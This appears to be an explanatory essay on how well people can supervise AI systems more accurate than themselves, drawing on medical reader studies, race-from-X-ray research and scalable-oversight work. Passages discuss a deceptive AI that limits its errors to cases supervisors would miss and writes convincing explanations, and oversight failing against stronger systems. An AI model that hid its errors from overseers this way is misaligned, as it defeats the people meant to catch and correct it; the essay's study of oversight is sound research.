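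GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, and the formula helps to explain why in the step-by-step group. Those radiologists were roughly 8 to 12 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a correct one. But the team was still right less than 80% of the time, so although the radiologists often recognized wrong advice, the answers they replaced it with must have been right at most about half the time.

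Other experiments are less encouraging about explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across all the kinds of explanation tested. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI. The predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy below its baseline, to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% with explanations, which was not a significant improvement.

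### Agreeing with the AI and following it

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* covers more than 1,000 decisions about Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The researchers recorded what examiners decided before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, and whether the suggestion was right.

The examiners' final decision was correct 74% of the time. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. The AI was right in 85% of cases if that 16% refers to all decisions, or 82% if it refers only to those with correct advice. The examiners therefore followed between 81% and 84% of the correct advice, and reached the right answer in 30% to 36% of the cases where the advice was wrong. These rates are close to the invented ones above and, as in that example, the examiners with AI did worse than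 the AI would have done alone, here by 8 to 11 points.

In 61% of all decisions, the examiner was right at first, the AI agreed, and the examiner kept the same answer, so most of the agreement was not due to the AI. The AI's correct advice turned a wrong decision into a right one in another 8%. Non-experts were more likely than experts to benefit this way. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision after the AI had confirmed it. This is hard to explain and may be a chance result (P = 0.042).

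Clinicians can also make the same mistakes as the AI without having seen them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but the doctors could not see these diagnoses in a random selection of consultations.

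When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. So about 70% of what looked like following bad advice would probably have happened anyway. Seeing the suggestion may explain the difference of 17 percentage points, but that difference was not significant (P = 0.09).

The assistant still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with visible advice and 62.3% without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, 2.7 to 22.6 points). The comparison favored the assistant because the doctors without it could not look anything up. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

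Telling doctors to be more skeptical may stop them from copying the AI's mistakes, but it won't help with mistakes they would have made themselves. To catch those, they need other evidence, such as a test result or the opinion of someone who reasons differently.

### Whether to look at the advice first

Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a simple way to reduce deference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of skin disease led by Orson Xu. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were more likely to defer to it, especially if a language model had written an explanation. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, people without medical training judged moles more accurately with every kind of explanation, largely because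 they deferred to the AI.

Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that seems to recommend the opposite. Suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference if they saw them afterward. Both results can be true, because deferring to a system that is usually right improves the average score. If the clinician in the invented example becomes more deferential, and *a* rises from 0.85 to 0.97 while *r* falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the team's accuracy rises from 72% to 79%. But the clinician now corrects only one wrong answer per 100 cases instead of four.

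The clinician has become much worse at catching the system's errors, which matters if the hospital employs them to do that. A trial that reports only team accuracy would not show this decline, and its result would look like a success. It may be one for a hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses this year.

### Emanuel, Khosla and the American Medical Association

In August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, an essay in *JAMA*, argued that doctors may soon do more harm than good by checking AI. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, Khosla's son Neal, and Abe Baker-Butler. Medical Economics quotes their central claim that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also "surpasses human-AI hybrids," so a human who steps in to correct its errors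 will probably make the results worse.

*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) summarizes an essay arguing that generative AI matches or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. The authors expect AI that works without a doctor to be ready for some medical work, and perhaps much of it, by 2030. They warn that doctors who rely on AI will lose skills, which would widen the gap between doctors and AI.

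Two of the authors have a financial interest in the answer. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses an investment in a primary-care start-up that his son co-founded. Doctors supervise AI assistants there, so this investment is in the hybrid model that the essay expects AI to overtake. Fitt Insider notes that Vinod Khosla also backs OpenAI and that Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai.

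The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US doctors, insists that physicians remain in charge. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also questioned whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" amounts to practicing medicine. These points are a good reason to keep doctors in hospitals, but they do not address whether doctors improve the AI's diagnoses.

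Whyte's objections to the evidence are more relevant. According to IT之家's account of a *WIRED* report, he said some of the studies the essay cites were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and some contradict its conclusions. His example was a study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot.

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in healthcare, takes a position between the two. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply to his criticism of Emanuel and Baker-Butler's essay. The reply quotes him as agreeing that AI will often do better when someone supplies a curated set of facts, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way." He thinks the essay neglects what doctors contribute beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment. He had also cited an Oxford study in which laypeople using AI did much worse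 at diagnosis than the AI did with prepared cases.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that the Oxford participants were describing someone else's symptoms. One participant described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache," which Emanuel and Baker-Butler say a real patient would not do. Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients, with access to the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were worse.

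This is more realistic than a written case, and it fits the pattern in the experiments. Some physicians, though, may not have read the AI recommendations available to them. If so, the result shows that AI outperformed doctors in those visits, but not how well the doctors judged its advice.

The essay's claim is well supported for tasks where AI is consistently better than people alone. In the Goh and Spitzer trials, the Barrett's study and the EchoNext comparison, the AI outperformed the clinicians, and adding a clinician lowered its score. But AI is consistently better at fewer tasks than the essay implies. The prostate AI, for example, only matched radiologists' routine readings. When two readers are equally accurate and make different mistakes, each has a good chance of catching the other's, so removing one could lower accuracy.

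The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. In the invented example, the clinician rejects three of the system's correct answers for each error they correct. That could still be worthwhile if the corrected errors are mostly missed heart attacks and the rejected answers mostly concern minor complaints. None of these experiments breaks down its results by how much harm each error would have done, which Spitzer and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

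### How far this applies to supervision

The experiments show that people can detect some errors by a system more accurate than they are. The radiologists in the step-by-step group rejected 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses while accepting more than 90% of the correct ones. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which powered the Spanish assistant, are old models. If a system were 95% accurate, the same radiologists would still discard 6% to 9% of its correct answers. That is more answers than the 5% that are wrong, so they would lower the system's accuracy even if they corrected every error.

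The systems' errors were also unintentional. GPT-4 was not designed to deceive radiologists, so some of its errors were presumably easy to notice. A deceptive system could limit its errors to cases where the clinician was unlikely to spot them, and could write a convincing explanation for each. Errors were not targeted this way in Spitzer's experiment, but convincing explanations for wrong diagnoses are a concern even without intent. Whenever step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, the explanation was also wrong and supported that diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues came closer to testing a deceptive system by using biased predictions, but their AI did not adapt its errors to the person reading them.

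In other ways the experiments made supervision harder than it would be at work. Participants in the Spitzer and Goh studies could not examine the patient, order another scan or wait to see how the illness developed, and the Spanish doctors could not request blood tests or imaging. A radiologist who doubted GPT-4's answer could use only one or two images and a paragraph of text to find a better one. Time was not always a problem, since Spitzer and colleagues set no upper limit and Goh's doctors spent around nine minutes on each case.

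Better ways to investigate a case should improve all three of the clinician's numbers. Suppose the clinician in the invented example can order one further test whenever they disagree with the system, and this raises *a* to 0.95, *r* to 0.60 and *c* to 0.90. The team's accuracy would then be 87%, 7 percentage points higher than the system's alone. These values are also invented, but a trial that gave clinicians such a test could measure the real ones.

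## Which claim matters for supervising more capable systems

The clinicians in the previous section were checking systems that often did better than they did. Researchers who work on scalable oversight expect people to be in that position in many more fields, so it matters which medical results they learn from. There are reasonable arguments for three answers:

- **Unpracticed tasks matter more,** because they show that AI systems can use information their supervisors can't see.
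- **Practiced tasks matter more,** because people train and check AI with expert judgment, which becomes unreliable once the AI is better than the experts.
- **Neither settles much,** because researchers can prove an AI's superiority only where they have the right answers, and there supervisors could use those answers in place of their own judgment.

The last argument is right about most of the published evidence. But researchers can address it by hiding the right answers from the supervisors until an experiment ends.

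### Reading race from an X-ray

The best evidence about information that supervisors can't see comes from *Reading Race* (2021), in which Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained standard networks to predict from an X-ray alone whether a patient identified as Black, white or Asian. They treated race as a social category rather than a biological one, so they used the patient's own report as the correct answer. The journal version is *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

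In the preprint, the networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 when tested on new patients from the collection of chest X-rays they were trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on collections from other hospitals. Asian patients were sometimes harder to identify, with an AUC as low as 0.89. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

The researchers looked for a simple explanation but found none. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together gave 0.65. A network given only one-ninth of the image usually did almost as well as one given all of it. Some networks still worked on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

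Race is harder to predict from some kinds of image than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race much less accurately. The race predictions also transferred poorly between hospitals and seemed to depend on other differences between patient groups.

The X-ray result and the prediction of sex from the retina both fit the economist Alex Tabarrok's 2018 view of AI as an "alien intelligence." The networks rely on something people have not managed to identify. This becomes a problem for supervisors only if a system uses the information in decisions they are supposed to check.

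### Does a disease detector use race?

To test whether this could happen by accident, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease on chest X-rays. They replaced its final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a diagnosis, with one trained to predict race from the same features, and left the rest unchanged. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

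The preprint warned that if a model secretly used race to misclassify all Black patients, "radiologists would not be able to tell" from the same images. In the journal version, Gichoya and colleagues wrote that human oversight is "of limited use" against the problem.

But a network can carry information without using it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with colored shapes. Suppose a program sorts the shapes by color, using two measurements. Someone else might be able to tell the circles from the crosses by combining the same two measurements differently, but the program would still not be using shape to decide color.

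They then repeated the experiment with a network trained only on ordinary photographs. With a new final layer, it predicted race about as well as the disease detector did. On one collection, both had an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. Even a network with random settings reached 0.67. So the test mainly shows that race is easy to extract from an X-ray with almost any large set of features, and reveals little about what the disease detector learned.

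Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease detectors used race, although they could not rule out a weak effect. The 0.86 therefore shows only that a disease detector could misuse race.

### Did anyone test radiologists?

Banerjee and colleagues had five radiologists examine heat maps of what the networks had used, but did not measure how well radiologists could identify a patient's race. They nevertheless stated in the preprint that the task "is not possible for human experts." In the journal version, they more carefully call this a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists."

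Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later supplied the missing human baseline in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They asked three radiologists, each with more than 10 years' experience in chest imaging, to judge race, sex and age from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists were only slightly better than chance at race but did fairly well at sex. A simple classifier using the features of a disease-detection model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

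The radiologists had no training on the task, so their scores don't show what people could learn. But the warning is about radiologists as they work now, and the belief seems correct for them.

The warning also assumes that radiologists would have to see race in the image to notice the misuse. A radiologist who can't see a patient's race can still see pneumonia that the model missed. If a model cleared every Black patient, the radiologists checking it would find many errors. They might not realize what the errors had in common, but they could find out from the patients' records.

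### Finding misuse without reading the image

Anyone with a list of the AI's errors and the patients' recorded race can compare error rates between groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made such comparisons across collections totaling more than 700,000 chest X-rays, counting how often networks labeled a sick patient as healthy. In the collection that recorded race and insurance, this happened more often to Black and Hispanic patients and to those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Nobody had to recognize race in an X-ray to discover this. Banerjee and colleagues began their work because earlier comparisons had found racial disparities that nobody could explain.

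This answers the warning well as Banerjee and colleagues stated it. An audit would catch a model that misclassified every Black patient after a handful of confirmed cases. Subtler misuse takes much more data to detect. If a model missed 10% of disease in one group and 15% in another, an audit would need about 680 patients with confirmed disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

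A difference in error rates also doesn't show that the model is using race. In one collection, the model in Glocker's study wrongly cleared 25% of sick Black patients, compared with 19% of sick white patients. When the researchers rebalanced the test data so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the figures were 21% and 20%. But in another collection, the model detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients who had it than in white patients who had it, and rebalancing did not remove that gap (72% against 78%).

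The labels used as correct answers can be biased too. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used labels that software had extracted from clinical records, and they point out that the doctors who wrote those records may have underdiagnosed the same groups. Suppose doctors record 90% of the disease in white patients and 80% in Black patients, and a model copies them perfectly. An audit against the records would show no missed cases in either group, even though the model misses 10% of cases in white patients and 20% in Black patients. To detect those misses, auditors would need evidence of disease that doesn't depend on the doctors' records.

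Auditors can also only compare groups that someone has recorded. A network might infer a patient's income or which clinic took the X-ray, but if the data doesn't include these, nobody can check whether they affect its errors. Studies of unpracticed tasks are most useful to supervisors here, because they show which characteristics a system could be using and therefore which ones an audit should include.

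They also show that people can't confirm by eye that they have removed information from an image. Some developers of AI for an eye disease of premature babies convert color photographs of the retina into gray maps of the blood vessels, partly to remove differences in pigment. *Not Color Blind* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a study of 245 infants, found that networks could still use these maps to tell Black babies from white babies almost perfectly, even after the researchers had deleted all but the faintest pixels and the maps looked completely black.

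Developers may be able to partly remove such information. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that certain changes to the training images made it harder for AI to detect race and made its diagnoses fairer. But a person can't tell from the images whether this has worked, so developers need to check with another network or compare error rates.

### When experts' judgments train the system

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. Radiologists label scans, for example, and people choose the better of two chatbot answers. This works well while the judges are better than the system, but once the system surpasses them, their corrections can make it worse.

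In the first section's invented example, the AI disagreed with the panel of experts on 140 of 1,000 cases and was right in 95 of them. Training the AI to agree with the panel would correct 45 errors and introduce 95. The panel would then agree with the AI on every case and might conclude that the training had gone well.

This can't happen with sex prediction from the retina, because ophthalmologists don't supply the labels. Practiced tasks are therefore closer to the problem that concerns scalable oversight researchers.

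However, the medical results support this argument less than they seem to. The best AI systems in the reader studies learned from biopsies and follow-up as well as from radiologists' work. When a system outperforms radiologists, developers can keep training it on new biopsy results, so experts' judgments fail as a training signal only where no better signal is available.

### The proof problem

Proving that an AI is better than experts requires correct answers established independently of the experts' judgment. Researchers who have those answers can also use them to train the system and measure its errors. Without them, supervisors have to rely on their own judgment, and nobody can prove that the AI is better than they are. The published proofs of superiority therefore come from the tasks that are easiest to supervise.

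Xu and colleagues' method, which uses agreement between people and machines, is only a partial exception because researchers still need some true answers to check its main assumption.

The truth may also come too late to help doctors supervise the AI. A radiologist has to decide this week whether a man needs a biopsy. If the answer is no and he has cancer, it may be years before anyone finds out. His outcome can help train the next version of the AI, but the radiologist has to decide whether to trust this one without it. Doctors can't check every answer with a biopsy, because biopsies cost money and can cause harm.

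Researchers can take old cases whose outcomes are now known, hide the outcomes, and ask people to supervise an AI using their own judgment and whatever help is being tested. They then compare the supervisors' decisions with the actual outcomes. This experiment can test a supervision method under conditions like those where nobody knows the answers.

### Early experiments with hidden answers

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a version of this called sandwiching. People who know less than a model about a subject try to get reliable answers from it, and experts who know more than the model judge the results. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment used this method, with correct exam answers in place of the experts. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did better than the model alone or people without it.

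That result was encouraging, but it may not have required much supervision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit came from a simple strategy of answering the questions people knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

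Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, they would score about 55%. Suppose also that a model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, they would score about 82%. This beats both the person and the model alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. The advantage over the model disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

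OpenAI researchers replaced the human supervisor with a weak model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023). They trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, including its mistakes, and used the true answers only to score the result. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

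where the student is the strong model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the same model trained on true ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

Strong models usually did better than the weaker models that supervised them. On language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's level with a supervisor only about as good as GPT-2. This is probably because the strong model had already learned a great deal about the task, and the weak labels mainly specified what to do. A strong model can also avoid learning mistakes that follow no pattern, but it can learn consistent ones, and experts who trained together may well make consistent mistakes.

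### Experts who can only rule answers out

More recent work considers problems that no single expert can solve. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be confident that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is correct. If the specialist says no, the researchers record whether the AI chose that answer.

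An AI that is right never chooses a ruled-out answer. An AI that is wrong has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. If *q* is the share of questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out answer, its accuracy is therefore

*A* = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2).

If an AI choosing among four options avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%. For an AI with 80% accuracy, an equally precise estimate takes 3.5 times as many labels that rule out one answer as labels that give the full answer when there are four options, and 11 times as many when there are 10.

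Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers, including medical ones, and found that it could measure a model's accuracy without using those answers. The method is useful when each case might belong to any specialty, as it might for Microsoft's generalists, but it still depends on the specialists being right about their own fields.

The formula is very sensitive to specialists' mistakes. Suppose there are four options, and specialists wrongly rule out their own disease in one in five of the patients who have it. They never make the opposite mistake, and their errors are independent of the AI's. About 6% of their "no" answers would then be wrong. An AI with a true accuracy of 90% would usually have chosen the correct answer in those cases, but the formula would count those answers as errors and estimate its accuracy at 74%. The method would therefore be most misleading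 when the practiced-task claim is true, that is, when an AI is better than the specialists at their own work.

### Judges who expect the model to be right

Supervisors of a very capable system will usually know that it is very capable. To test how this affects them, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer questions outside their expertise. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew it was usually right. All could discuss each question with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

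Reading both sides didn't help people overall, but it did help when the model was wrong, which is when a supervisor is most needed. A hospital or AI company that looked only at average accuracy would probably discard the method, although it might be worth keeping where the model's errors are especially harmful.

In a second study, people who checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Giving supervisors more time and information may therefore not be enough. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with simply accepting the model's answer.

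### Wider gaps and smaller checks

In most of the reader studies of practiced tasks, the AI was only somewhat better than the experts, but supervisors may one day face a much larger gap. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modeled oversight as a set of games between a weaker AI overseer and a stronger AI. It measured the gap between them with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against them.

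When the supervised system was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for stronger systems. No humans took part, so the figures don't predict how doctors would do. But they suggest that the task and the method can matter as much as the gap in ability, and that a method that works on a slightly better system may fail on a much better one.

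One way to supervise across a large gap in ability is to break a claim into small checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a person can safely accept a claim they could not have produced. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the AI responds. For example, a quick test for the product of two large tables of numbers catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Running five such tests reduces the chance of accepting a wrong answer to at most 1 in 32.

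People also make mistakes while checking. Someone who carries out each test correctly 97% of the time completes all five without a mistake only 86% of the time, so adding checks leads people to reject more true claims by accident.

Diagnosis has no obvious equivalent of this test. A radiologist can ask an AI to mark a tumor and measure it, but nobody knows how often a wrong diagnosis would fail that check. An experiment with hidden answers could measure this. Zhang and colleagues have so far simulated the process only with language models.

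### When there is no answer to hide

Researchers can hide an answer only if they have it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that for some of the most important work, researchers don't have the answer. They are concerned about a plan in which AI systems do most of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. That research involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding whether a large body of test results shows that a new system is safe.

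Training on human approval is a poor solution because it rewards errors that reviewers don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues also expect "alien mistakes," which reviewers may miss because people don't usually make them. This gives Tabarrok's phrase a more practical meaning, that an AI may be hard to supervise because its errors are unfamiliar, even on a task the supervisor has practiced for years.

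Dividing the work into smaller pieces may not help either, because the pieces share assumptions. If three independent safety tests each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three rest on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%. Three radiologists with the same training can also share a mistaken assumption, but a biopsy will eventually reveal the error. For an advanced AI, the equivalent test might be to release it and see whether it causes a disaster.

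Most evidence on AI doing safety research comes from tasks that researchers can score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI on ten known failures that benchmarks or automated tools can measure, with 28 human researchers for comparison. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

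### An experiment on prostate scans

Prostate MRI would be a good subject for an experiment with hidden answers. Radiologists read these scans routinely, the AI in PI-CAI outperformed the recruited radiologists, and biopsies and follow-up later establish the correct answer. The researchers would use old scans that the AI was not trained on, from men who all had a biopsy regardless of their MRI result and were followed for at least three years. Radiologists from other hospitals would supervise the AI and would not see the outcomes until the end.

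The researchers would randomly assign each radiologist to one way of supervising the AI:

- They see the AI's answer and accept or reject it.
- They first read the best arguments for and against cancer, as in Recchia's first study.
- They can ask the AI to mark the lesion, measure it and compare it with an earlier scan.

The researchers would compare each group with the AI alone and with radiologists who had no AI. They would report separately how many of the AI's errors each group caught and how many of its correct answers each group rejected. They could also repeat the experiment with a weaker and a stronger AI to see how the results change with the gap in ability between the AI and the radiologists.

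The researchers should also plant errors. They could secretly alter a copy of the AI so that it underestimates the risk in men scanned on one make of machine. Half the radiologists who supervise this copy would get a table of its past error rates by machine, age and race. This would test whether an audit can reveal misuse that nobody can see in the images. Since the scans are old, no patient would be at risk.

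Finally, the researchers would train new copies of the AI on each group's decisions and another copy on the biopsy results. If a copy trained on the radiologists' decisions did worse than the original AI, their supervision would have made the system less accurate. The radiologists could not know this until the researchers revealed the outcomes.

The size of the experiment would depend on how often the AI is wrong. Each group would need about 170 AI errors for the experiment to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that catches 40% of errors from one that catches 55%. At the PI-CAI system's accuracy, that would take around 950 scans per group if a quarter of the men had significant cancer. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, it would take about 3,400 scans per group. Many radiologists could share the work, but experiments like this will need more scans as AI improves.

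A cheaper version of the experiment could use a task that experts never practice. Ophthalmologists would supervise a network that predicts sex from retinal images, without seeing the patients' records, which already contain the correct answers. The gap in performance between the network and the experts would be much larger than with prostate scans. But the ophthalmologists would have no experience of the task and no opinions to defend, so the prostate version would better test how experts supervise a system when its answers conflict with their own.

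If a method failed on prostate scans, there would be little reason to trust it on problems where the correct answer never becomes known. Success would be harder to interpret, because radiologists have had years of biopsy results to learn from, and people who have to judge whether an advanced AI is safe will have had nothing comparable.
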